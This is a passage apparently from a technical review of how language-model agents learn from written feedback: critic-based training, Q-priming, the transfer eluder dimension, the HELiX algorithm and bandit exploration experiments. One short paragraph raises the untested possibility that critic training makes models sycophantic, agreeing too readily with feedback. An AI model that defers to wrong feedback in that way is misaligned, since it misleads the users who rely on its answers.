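| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
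| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Without a critic, the trained model scored almost five points higher than the untrained model on average across all ten tasks, but two tasks contributed most of the gain. The trained model was worse at code editing and slightly worse at a word-chaining game.

Transcripts suggest how training changed the model's response to feedback. In one HardMath2 problem, the untrained model wrongly assumed that the solution becomes small far from the origin. When the critic pointed this out, the model replied that it should keep its answer and repeated the same formula. After another comment, it repeated the formula again without any reasoning. The trained model dropped the assumption and found the correct answer on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues call the missing ability in-context plasticity. They illustrate it with a few selected conversations,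 so the term describes the behaviour without explaining it.

They also trained a model to predict the critic's comments without seeing the solution, much like Song and colleagues' feedback modelling. The model could then criticise its own attempts, and it did better with its own criticism than with that of an outside critic that knew the answer.

Training with a critic that always has the correct answer may teach the model to agree too readily, since the model has little to gain from doubting the critic. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility of sycophancy but didn't test for it. It could do real harm when the feedback is wrong.

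### Learning to ask for feedback

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, use nearly the same method with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Social meta-learning is a term from psychology for how children learn to learn from other people. The two teams share most of their members, so the results aren't independent confirmation, but this paper has more controls.

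The model was trained on conversations of at most four turns but kept improving for up to ten turns in tests. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem, was about as accurate on the first turn but fell further behind with each round of feedback. The ability to use feedback transferred between mathematics and programming, in both directions. Fine-tuning on successful conversations worked less well than reinforcement learning.

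Using a stronger model as the critic during training made little difference. This eases the concern, raised by Song and colleagues' results, that the gains might depend on a stronger model passing on its knowledge. Even the most capable models could train with a critic that is a copy of themselves and has seen the answers.

Cook and colleagues also tested problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. Gemma solved 92.0% of a set of simple mathematics problems when it saw each one in full, but 62.7% when the details arrived over several turns. Training on conversations raised the second figure to 69.9%, which still left most of the gap, while training on single answers raised it to 63.7%. The training problems were always complete from the start, so the model trained on conversations had learned something more general than how to respond to corrections.

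Asking for missing details is a better response, but training on conversations alone made the model only slightly more likely to ask. Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called Q-priming, in which they fine-tuned the model on generated conversations where a question sometimes replaced a wrong answer. The probability of a replacement fell by a quarter each turn. They showed the model the solution so that it would write useful questions.

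On the piece-by-piece problems, the resulting model made far fewer premature attempts and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question. It also solved more of the ordinary mathematics problems than a model without this stage. A coding agent with the same habit might avoid the first failure by asking what `average_order` should return for a new customer before writing the function.

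## When can an agent learn from words alone, and how much faster than from rewards?

When an agent fails to improve, the feedback may be poor or the model may ignore it, so experiments rarely show how much the agent could have learned from it. Xu and colleagues study this question with a mathematical model of an agent that makes full use of the feedback it reads but never sees a reward. They work out when such an agent can learn, and how many attempts different kinds of feedback can save. They presented a first version of the work at a workshop in July 2025 as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, and the full version at ICML in 2026.

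### An agent that never sees its score

In each round $t$, the agent picks an action $A_t$ from a finite set and reads feedback $O_t$. The action also earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent does not see. An action can be anything from a guess to a complete program. The agent aims to keep its regret low.

Xu and colleagues assume that some text can describe the task completely. They call such a text a hypothesis, $\eta$. It determines the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every action $a$ and the distribution $f_\eta(a)$ of the feedback on that action. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe a user who enjoys fantasy films made in this century. For a video game, it might describe the logic of the game's code. The agent starts with a large set of hypotheses, one of which, $\eta^*$, is true.

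Nothing so far connects the feedback to the reward, and the agent can't learn without such a connection. Suppose a program recommends film A or film B every evening, and loses a point whenever it picks the one the user doesn't enjoy. The user enjoys only one of them but always replies "Thanks!", so the program behaves the same way whichever film that is. If it recommends A on 40 evenings out of 100, it loses 60 points with a user who enjoys A and 40 with a user who enjoys B. The two losses add up to 100 however the program chooses, so one of them is at least 50, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of evenings. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for an agent that learns from comparisons, where the replies are fair coin flips whichever option is better.

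### Three assumptions

To connect feedback and reward, Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The agent can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. Given the description of the fantasy fan, it can judge how much that user would enjoy a particular film. In practice, a language model would make this judgement.
2. The agent has a hypothesis verifier, a function $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that gives hypothesis $\eta$ a penalty between 0 and 1 for conflicting with feedback $o$ on action $a$. A penalty of 0 means that they are consistent.
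3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that no hypothesis gets a lower average penalty than the true one. In symbols, for every action $a$ and every hypothesis $\eta$ that might be true,

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_\eta(a)}\left[\ell(a,O,\eta')\right].$$

The agent doesn't have to know what feedback each hypothesis would produce. This makes the model more realistic, because predicting a critic's words is much harder than checking whether a description of the task conflicts with them. Xu and colleagues also show how to relax the assumptions to allow for small errors.

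The paper illustrates the verifier with a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, each of which is a hypothesis. The agent guesses heads or tails, and the feedback is "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a hypothesis a penalty of 1 if the feedback would be impossible under it, and 0 otherwise. If the agent guesses heads and reads "match", the coin must have landed heads, which rules out a chance of 0. The verifier can never rule out 0.1 or 0.5, because heads and tails are both possible under each.

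The verifier can't confirm a hypothesis either. A coin that lands tails 20 times in a row may have no chance of heads, but a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads would also produce that run about 12% of the time. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to unit tests, since a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

A more sensitive verifier extracts more information from the same words. The agent can infer how the coin landed from its guess and the feedback. A hypothesis's penalty is the squared difference between the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the hypothesis's chance of heads. The table shows the average penalties.

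| True chance of heads | Penalty for "0" | Penalty for "0.1" | Penalty for "0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The true hypothesis has the lowest average in every row, as the third assumption requires, even in the two rows where randomness alone gives it a penalty. But a few tosses can still mislead the agent. A coin with a 0.1 chance of heads lands tails five times in a row 59% of the time, and the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0 then has the lowest total penalty. So the agent has to keep every hypothesis whose penalty is close to the lowest.

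Richer feedback can speed up learning. Xu and colleagues imagine a reply that adds "the coin seems tail-heavy", which would let a suitable verifier reject a heads probability of 0.5 after one toss.

### The transfer eluder dimension

The three assumptions don't guarantee that an agent learns. A verifier that never gives a penalty satisfies all three, since every hypothesis then ties for the lowest average penalty, but the agent learns nothing from it. Learning depends on how quickly the penalties narrow down the possible rewards. Xu and colleagues measure this by adapting the eluder dimension from Russo and Van Roy's *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013).

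The original eluder dimension applies to an agent that sees its rewards. Loosely, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could disprove a theory that fit all the earlier results (*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, 2022). It therefore limits how long the agent's uncertainty can last (*The Tilted Sampling Problem*, 2026). Three slot machines with unrelated payouts have an eluder dimension of 3, because the agent can be wrong about each in turn. If the agent knows that all three pay the same amount, the dimension is 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the dimension is roughly $d$ times a logarithmic factor, however many actions there are.

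Xu and colleagues change the evidence that the agent uses to tell theories apart. In their transfer eluder dimension, the evidence is feedback, but the theories still have to disagree about the reward. Let $\Delta(a;\eta,\eta')$ be the extra penalty that $\eta$ would collect on action $a$, on average, if $\eta'$ were true. "Extra" means above the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get there, which removes the part due to noise. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

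$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(a_i;\eta,\eta')\le\epsilon^2 \quad\text{implies}\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon .$$

An action $a$ is independent of the earlier actions if some two hypotheses differ by more than a given tolerance about its reward, even though the feedback so far wouldn't separate them. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$.

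The coin example shows how much the dimension depends on the verifier. Let the reward be the chance of a correct guess, and let $\epsilon$ be less than 0.4. With the verifier that only checks for impossible results, the dimension is infinite. The hypotheses 0.1 and 0.5 give rewards for guessing heads that differ by 0.4, and no feedback separates them, so guessing heads remains independent however often the agent does it. With the squared penalty and the same feedback, the dimension is 1.

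The dimension limits regret because it limits how often the agent can overestimate an action's reward by more than $\epsilon$. Suppose that the feedback contains no noise and that the agent always takes the action with the highest reward under any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If the true reward is more than $\epsilon$ below that highest reward, the action must have been independent of the earlier ones, so this can happen at most as many times as the dimension. With noisy feedback, the limit is higher but still proportional to the dimension. The guarantee for HELiX, an algorithm proposed by Xu and colleagues, relies on this argument.

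### Five steps with ten options each

Suppose the solution to a maths problem is a hidden sequence of $L$ steps, with $n$ options for each. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 5 steps and 10 options for each, there are 100,000 possible solutions. Xu and colleagues derive the order of the transfer eluder dimension for four kinds of feedback. The last column below adds the maximum number of failures for an agent that never tries a solution the feedback has ruled out.

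| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of the dimension | With 5 steps and 10 options | Most failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | $n^L$ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| "The first mistake is in step 3." | $nL$ | 50 | 45 |
| "The first mistake is in step 3, which should be option 7." | $L$ | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", each failure rules out one solution. If the feedback also locates the first mistake, the agent can keep the steps before it and try another option for the wrong step. With five steps and ten options for each, the agent fails at most nine times per step, or 45 times in total. If the feedback also gives the correct option for the wrong step, the agent fails at most once per step, however many options there are.

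The gap widens quickly as problems get longer. With ten steps, the four orders are 10 billion, 100, 10 and 1. This is what Xu and colleagues mean when they say that learning from rich feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from reward. In their other example, the agent has to find a hidden string of zeros and ones, and the feedback tells it whether each digit is right. If the string has 20 digits, an agent that sees only the reward faces about a million possibilities. With feedback on each digit, the transfer eluder dimension is 1, because a single attempt reveals the whole string.

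The values of 50 and 5 in the table hold only under a restriction that the definition leaves out. As written, the definition allows a different pair of hypotheses for each action in the sequence. Suppose we list 10,000 attempts, each with a different combination of the first four steps. For each attempt, one hypothesis is that the attempt is the correct solution, and the other is that the correct solution differs from it only in step 5. Every earlier attempt goes wrong at the same step under both hypotheses and gets the same correction, so feedback on those attempts can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Each attempt is therefore independent of the earlier ones, and the dimension is at least 10,000 for both kinds of feedback.

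Xu and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by keeping the hypotheses fixed along the sequence. Their conclusion still holds because their regret analysis only requires the true solution to stay fixed, as it does for a real agent. The proofs also contain a slip in the printed penalties for the correction and the full solution, which penalise a hypothesis for agreeing with the feedback instead of disagreeing with it.

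### How much of the advantage would a real agent see?

The comparison assumes an agent that knows nothing about the solution. A language model can usually make a good guess at each step, which shrinks the advantage of corrections. Suppose it gets each of the $L$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With only a verdict, an agent that starts afresh each time needs $1/p^L$ tries on average. With corrections, it fails once for each step it gets wrong, so it needs $1 + L(1-p)$ tries on average.

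| Chance of getting a step right | Average tries with a verdict | Average tries with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 412 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 1.25 |

Corrections help an agent that hardly ever succeeds far more than one that usually does, which gains very little from them. The same pattern appeared in training, where critiques helped most on questions that the model had always failed.

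The exponential gap also depends on a reward that gives no partial credit. If the reward were the share of correct steps, an agent could change one step at a time, check whether its score rose, and find the solution in fewer than 50 attempts. The position of the first mistake is itself a number from 1 to 5, so the calculation shows that detailed information is valuable, but not that it has to come in words. Language does have a practical advantage, because a critic can point to a wrong step without anyone first designing a rule for scoring steps.

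An experiment with the code-breaking game Mastermind found a smaller but clear benefit. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) wrote a program that searches for a hidden three-colour code by testing rules such as "the second colour is red". In one version, the feedback showed only whether the rules under test conflicted with it. In the other, the feedback could also name a true rule that the guess had broken.

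| Possible colours | Possible rules | Rules tested without names | Rules tested with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 29.4 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 60 | 50.8 | 18.1 |

With 20 colours, the program also found the code more often when the feedback named rules (99% of the time, compared with 74% when it didn't). The advantage was two- to fivefold rather than exponential, because even the weaker feedback let the program test one rule at a time. It had 60 rules to choose from, whereas feedback only on whole codes would have left it with 8,000 possibilities.

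Li and colleagues prove upper bounds that fit part of this pattern. Without names, their bound on the number of tests grows roughly with the number of possible rules. With names, it grows with the number of true rules divided by the chance that the feedback reveals a missing one. In the experiment, even with names, the number of tests rose as colours were added, though more slowly.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a study of how to match users with language models, finds a smaller theoretical benefit. One unit of informative language lowers the upper bound on regret by one unit but doesn't change how fast the bound grows. This doesn't conflict with the hidden-solution result, because CUPID adds language to a method that already works without it, whereas the hidden-solution problem compares good feedback with a reward that is almost always zero.

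### Feedback that reveals the reward

It would be odd if an agent could do worse by reading a full critique than by seeing a score. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension rules this out, in one sense, for feedback that they call discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if a hypothesis that is wrong about the reward of an action always gets a noticeable penalty there. Formally, with $\Delta$ again standing for the extra penalty, there must be a constant $C$ such that, for every action $a$ and every hypothesis $\eta$,

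$$|r_{\eta^*}(a)-r_\eta(a)|^2 \le C\,\Delta(a;\eta,\eta^*).$$

A film review is discriminative if the agent can read a star rating from it and the rating equals the reward on average. With a squared penalty, $C$ is 1. The same is true of the coin. If the true chance of heads is 0.1, the hypothesis 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the true value. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 difference in reward.

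The position of the first mistake is also discriminative, but less strongly. Xu and colleagues penalize a hypothesis by the squared difference between the reported and predicted positions, divided by $L^2$. If "no mistake" counts as position 6 in a five-step problem, a hypothesis that wrongly expects a mistake in step 5 is completely wrong about the reward but gets a penalty of only 1/25, so the constant $C$ is 25.

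The result is that

$$\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H},\,C\ell,\,\epsilon)\ \le\ \dim_{E}(\mathcal{R},\,\epsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hypotheses, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions they imply, and the penalties on the left are $C$ times as large. The proof takes the longest sequence of independent actions for the feedback and shows that it also counts as a sequence for the rewards:

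1. At each action in the sequence, some wrong hypothesis disagrees with the truth about the reward, although it has collected almost no extra penalty so far.
2. Because the feedback is discriminative, a hypothesis with almost no extra penalty must have been nearly right about the rewards of all the earlier actions.
3. An agent that had seen those rewards couldn't have ruled the hypothesis out either, so the action is independent in the ordinary sense too.

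The ordinary eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence, so it can't be smaller. The idea is that an agent that can read the reward from the text can ignore the rest. Cheng and colleagues made a similar point about LLF-Bench, and the result extends that point to feedback that reflects the reward only on average.

"No harder" here refers only to a comparison of two dimensions that enter upper bounds on regret, not to the regret itself. The theorem also multiplies the penalties by $C$. In a noisy task this multiplies the noise too, so the agent may need many rounds to learn from feedback that only weakly reflects the reward.

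The theorem doesn't cover two common kinds of feedback, comparisons ("A is better than B") and expert demonstrations. Xu and colleagues classify both as not discriminative in general, because neither shows how much reward an action earns. The full solution in the five-step problem is an exception. Only one answer there earns any reward, so demonstrating it reveals the reward of every answer.

### An infinite dimension for an easy problem

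A dimension of 5 guarantees that an agent can learn quickly, but a problem with a large dimension may still be easy.

Suppose an agent can recommend any of 1,000 films, and the user always replies with the title of their favourite. The agent can recommend the right film from the second round onwards. But the replies don't reveal how much the user would enjoy the other 999 films, so they can never distinguish two hypotheses that have the same favourite but differ on how much the user would enjoy some other film. Recommending that other film is therefore independent of the past every time, and the transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

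The measure is also infinite for the user who always says "Thanks!", from whom the agent can learn nothing. If the agent saw an exact rating for each film it recommended, the ordinary eluder dimension would be at most 1,000. The measure therefore makes the helpful user look harder to learn from than exact ratings, even though the agent might need 1,000 rounds to collect those. The theorem about discriminative feedback doesn't rule this out, because naming a favourite isn't discriminative.

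The coin is an even simpler case. The chance of heads is never more than a half, so tails is a best guess under all three hypotheses. The agent therefore needs no feedback, yet the dimension is infinite with the less sensitive verifier.

The dimension requires the agent to learn the reward of every action, even though it only needs to know which action is best. HELiX partly avoids this problem by ending exploration once the remaining hypotheses share a best action, so it solves the film problem after one reply. Xu and colleagues also observe that language models tend to trust a plainly stated answer and act on it. The dimension doesn't account for this tendency or for HELiX's early stopping.

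Because of such cases, the dimension doesn't give a lower bound on regret, which is an amount that every algorithm must lose at least on some problem of the given kind. Without such a bound, nobody can use the dimension to show that a task requires many attempts whatever the algorithm. Xu and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest measuring how much information the feedback carries about the best action.

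The ordinary eluder dimension has a similar weakness. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls it overly pessimistic in some cases. When the rewards come from a single ReLU neuron, a basic part of many neural networks, the dimension is exponentially large, but a different algorithm can learn the rewards much faster than the dimension suggests.

A related line of theory does have lower bounds. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which reflects how much one decision reveals about the others. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) extended it to agents that never see their rewards, and proved upper and lower bounds. However, it assumes that the agent knows what feedback to expect under each possible model of the world. Xu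 and colleagues drop this assumption because a critic's language is hard to model accurately.

Even with that extra knowledge, the two bounds don't match. Foster and colleagues show that learning with hidden rewards is equivalent to finding a stable outcome in games with several players. They construct two families of games with the same rewards and the same statistical distances between the observations. Getting within $\epsilon$ of a stable outcome takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ rounds in one family and $1/\epsilon^2$ in the other. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 100 rounds against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any measure that depends only on the rewards and those distances has the same value for both families, so it can't explain this difference. A better version of the transfer eluder dimension could well have the same limitation.

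### What the model leaves out

In Xu and colleagues' model, an action never changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. This assumption fits a recommender, or a coding agent that submits complete versions of `average_order`, but not the customer-service agent, whose change to the watch locked the delivery address and so limited which later actions could succeed.

One way round this is to treat a whole plan as a single action, as in the five-step problem. The number of possible actions then grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and the agent gets feedback only after finishing the plan. Xu and colleagues also describe an extension in which the task changes from round to round, for example from one function to another. Their analysis still applies, but only if the agent's actions don't influence which task comes next.

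*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret for multi-turn tasks. The agent chooses among $K$ candidate policies and gets a hint at every turn and one reward for the whole task. If $V$ measures how badly the hints predict the rewards, every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{KV}$ on some sequence of tasks, so quadrupling $V$ doubles the bound. But this agent sees a reward after each task, so the result doesn't supply the missing bound for agents that learn from words alone.

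The model also assumes a fixed critic whose comments depend only on the current action, but real critics respond to the whole conversation. A user who has asked three times for the same change may write shorter replies each time, or give up and accept the result. Xu and colleagues sketch a version in which feedback can depend on anything, but they leave proving guarantees for it to future work.

Finally, the agent learns by keeping a set of hypotheses and discarding those that conflict with the feedback. This models in-context learning, but not how a training step changes a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues are therefore drawing an analogy when they use the transfer eluder dimension to explain Critique-GRPO, and no theorem yet establishes how many training steps a critique saves.

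## Does the algorithm with guarantees work with a real language model?

Xu and colleagues turned their analysis into an algorithm called HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). They prove that HELiX learns if the agent can check every hypothesis against the feedback. No language model can do this on a realistic task, so their experiments use a version that approximates each step with a prompt, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

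### How HELiX chooses an action

The agent starts with every hypothesis in play and takes a random action. In each later round it does the following:

1. It averages the verifier's penalties for each hypothesis so far, and discards any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a set tolerance.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. If not, it finds the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis gives to any action, and takes that action.

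Suppose an agent that recommends films has two hypotheses left, that the user loves fantasy or that the user loves thrillers. If the user loves fantasy, the best fantasy film would earn a reward of 0.9 and the best thriller 0.2. If the user loves thrillers, the thriller would earn 0.8 and the fantasy film 0.3. The best film depends on which hypothesis is true, so the agent recommends the fantasy film, which has the highest possible reward. Either the user enjoys it, or the user complains and the complaint counts against the fantasy hypothesis. This principle, optimism under uncertainty, comes from bandit algorithms such as UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), which favour options that might still turn out to be very good.

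The early stopping in step 2 solves the problem of the user who always names a favourite film. An action that is best under every remaining hypothesis is the best action, as long as the true hypothesis is one of them.

### How fast the losses shrink

Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem limits regret after $T$ rounds to the order of

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension, and $N$ is the number of hypotheses, where those that the verifier can barely distinguish count as one. The average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Bandit algorithms that receive rewards directly typically have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so halving their average loss takes only four times as many rounds.

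The slower rate comes from the tolerance in step 1. Let $\beta_T$ be the tolerance for total penalties after $T$ rounds. The main term in the proof is $2\sqrt{3d\beta_T T}$, so a looser tolerance means more regret. But if the tolerance is too tight, bad luck could eliminate the true hypothesis. If the agent knows only that penalties lie between 0 and 1, chance alone can raise the true hypothesis's total penalty above another's by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, just as the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. With $\beta_T$ of order $\sqrt{T}$, the main term is of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$.

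A squared penalty allows a much tighter tolerance. Suppose that the agent can read a noisy rating from each piece of feedback, that the rating equals the reward on average, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the reward the hypothesis predicts. If a wrong hypothesis misjudges the reward by $g_i$ in round $i$, and the rating contains noise $e_i$, its extra penalty compared with the truth is

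$$g_i^2 + 2g_ie_i .$$

Noise therefore matters only in rounds where the hypothesis is wrong, and each of those rounds also adds a penalty of $g_i^2$. Let $S$ be the sum of these penalties and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Noise that favors the wrong hypothesis by $z$ standard deviations can put it ahead by $2z\sigma\sqrt{S}-S$, which is at most $z^2\sigma^2$ however many rounds have passed. The tolerance can then stay almost constant, and regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

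Neither rate is very informative about short tasks. The five-step problem with corrections has a dimension of 5 and 100,000 hypotheses. With those values, the constants in the general proof keep the bound above $T$ until about round 370,000. An agent can't lose more than 1 per round, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then. Yet an agent that simply follows the corrections solves the problem by its sixth attempt.

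### Replacing the steps with prompts

In the prompted version, the hypotheses are the model's own thoughts. The model first writes several different thoughts about the task (three in the experiments), each with the action that follows from it. Then, in response to a separate prompt, it scores every action under every thought from 0 to 1, which produces a score matrix. To save further calls, no separate verifier checks the thoughts. Xu and colleagues assume that a model with the history in its prompt will write thoughts that fit that history.

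To see how the matrix works, suppose the agent is playing Battleship and has hit a five-cell ship at C3 and C4. If the ship lies along row C, it can occupy only C1–C5, C2–C6 or C3–C7. Each thought proposes one shot. The scores are invented for this example.

| Thought | C2 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship is at C1–C5, so fire at C2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The ship is at C2–C6, so fire at C5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
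| The ship is at C3–C7, so fire at C6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

C5 has the top score in every row, so the agent fires there. At the start of the game, there is no such agreement:

| Thought | B2 | D5 | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship is near the top left, so fire at B2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A ship is near the centre, so fire at D5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A ship is near the bottom right, so fire at G7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

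The agent fires at D5, which has the highest score in the matrix.

In practice, ties for the highest score are common, because a model usually gives an action close to the maximum score under the thought that produced it. If all three scores on the diagonal were 1.0, the agent would fire at B2, because the tie-breaking rule prefers the thought the model wrote first. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because models tend to write their best idea first. But that idea is probably close to what a plain prompt would produce, so the "optimistic" step may often explore very little.

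One variant handles ties better by also asking the model for some random actions. For each thought, it subtracts the average score of these random actions from the scores of the other actions. A vague thought such as "fire anywhere" gives every action a high score, so the subtraction removes its advantage over a specific thought.

The scores may also measure the wrong thing. The scoring prompt has the model judge whether an action is "aligned with the hypothesis", rather than how much reward it would earn. In a transcript from the paper, the thought is that a two-cell ship might be around A5 and that A5 is worth checking, although by the paper's description the game had no two-cell ship. The model scores A5 at 1.0, E2 at 0.1 and E5 at 0.3, which mostly repeats the thought's recommendation.

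### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested the prompted version on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model since superseded. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and the feedback described each hit or miss and showed the board. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover every safe square. The software scored moves with a reward hidden from the agent, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it or 0.2 for uncovering a safe square. An earlier version of the paper also used Wordle.

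In the main baseline, the same model was given a plain prompt, wrote one thought and took one action. HELiX collected more reward in both games, and agents built to explore had an especially large lead in Minesweeper. A version without the agreement check did worse than full HELiX, and the variant with random actions did best. Xu and colleagues also built a baseline that sometimes replaces the model's choice with an unusual one. Comparing HELiX with this baseline could show whether any kind of exploration is enough, but in discussing the results they compare HELiX only with the plain prompt and its own variants.

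| Agent | Tokens, Battleship | Tokens, Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 698,873 | 553,389 |
| HELiX without the agreement check | 3,151,173 (4.5×) | 2,538,838 (4.6×) |
| HELiX | 2,812,856 (4.0×) | 2,064,156 (3.7×) |

The agreement check reduced token use by 11% and 19%, probably because the agent finished its games sooner. But HELiX still used about four times as many tokens as the plain prompt, and no baseline used a similar number in a simpler way, such as sampling several actions and taking the most common one. This control matters because majority voting beat debate between models when Huang and colleagues made such a comparison.

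The games also fall outside the theorem. In the theory, the best action in one round is the best in every round, while in Battleship a shot that scores on turn 5 is wasted on turn 6. Even if the theorem did cover the games, the prompted version departs from the algorithm at each step:

| Step | What the proof requires | What the prompted version does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hypotheses | Checks all of them and keeps every one that fits | Writes three thoughts |
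| Check the fit | Adds up the verifier's penalties | Trusts the model to fit the history |
| Look for agreement | Compares all actions under all remaining hypotheses | Compares three actions under three thoughts |
| Be optimistic | Takes the highest possible reward | Takes the highest score, often after a tie |

Three thoughts from one model call can easily agree when a fourth would have disagreed. The damage is limited because the agent writes new thoughts every turn, so a false agreement wastes one move and a forgotten hypothesis can return. Errors in the estimated rewards matter more, because errors of up to $\delta$ increase the regret bound by about $2\delta$ per round, or 4 points over a 20-turn game when $\delta$ is 0.1.

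Xu and colleagues checked one requirement, that the true hypothesis stays in the set. They went through ten Battleship games by hand and found it among the model's thoughts in about 96% of the steps. If failures were independent, more than half of all 20-turn games would still have at least one failure at that rate. The check presumably accepted thoughts that were merely compatible with the real board, because 96% seems too high for the complete layout of three ships, which a model could hardly guess before its first shot.

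The prompted version therefore keeps only the algorithm's design, which is to consider several explanations, act when they agree, and otherwise try something promising. Xu and colleagues say it's uncertain whether current models can propose diverse and faithful hypotheses or score actions fairly.

### Does a plain prompt explore too little?

Xu and colleagues liken a plain prompt to a greedy rule that always acts on a hypothesis that fits the history best, and they conjecture that this rule has no guarantee of low regret. To see why, suppose an agent tries two options once each. The old one always pays 0.5, and the new one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing. If the new option pays nothing on its only trial, the best-fitting estimate of its value is zero, and the agent never tries it again. This happens 40% of the time, and the agent then loses an average of 0.1 in every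 later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. Language feedback can simply state the reward, so the greedy rule has no general guarantee there either.

Whether prompted models follow the greedy rule is a separate question. Choi and colleagues had a model hand 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. In most runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 settled on one helper within a few rounds and stayed there, even when it was the worse one. Some mistakes are unavoidable with such a small difference, since even an agent that split the questions evenly would see the better helper ahead only about three times in four. That the models stopped checking the other helper is therefore more revealing than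 that they sometimes chose the worse one. In larger experiments, telling models to balance exploration with using what they knew often worked less well than choosing a helper at random.

A language model also starts with expectations about the options, which an ordinary bandit algorithm lacks. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with fixed rewards and varied only the options' names. The names were meaningless strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or descriptions that suggested which option was better. The misleading versions swapped the names of the best and worst options. The table shows regret in a clothing-recommendation task, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best option, 1 always choosing the worst, and 0.5 choosing at random.

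| Agent | Meaningless names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards contained no noise, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. With misleading ranks, the two open models almost never tried every option, and they performed much worse than chance. Gemini mostly explored properly and had trouble only with misleading descriptions. Each figure for a language model averages just ten runs, but the largest gaps are too wide to be random variation.

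Negative rewards made the models explore much more, even when the options differed by the same amounts. This may be because a model treats a reward of 25 as good enough even when 75 is available, but treats −75 as a failure. A warning about misleading names, especially with an instruction to explore, usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. A developer would have to know in advance whether the names were misleading to decide whether to include the warning.

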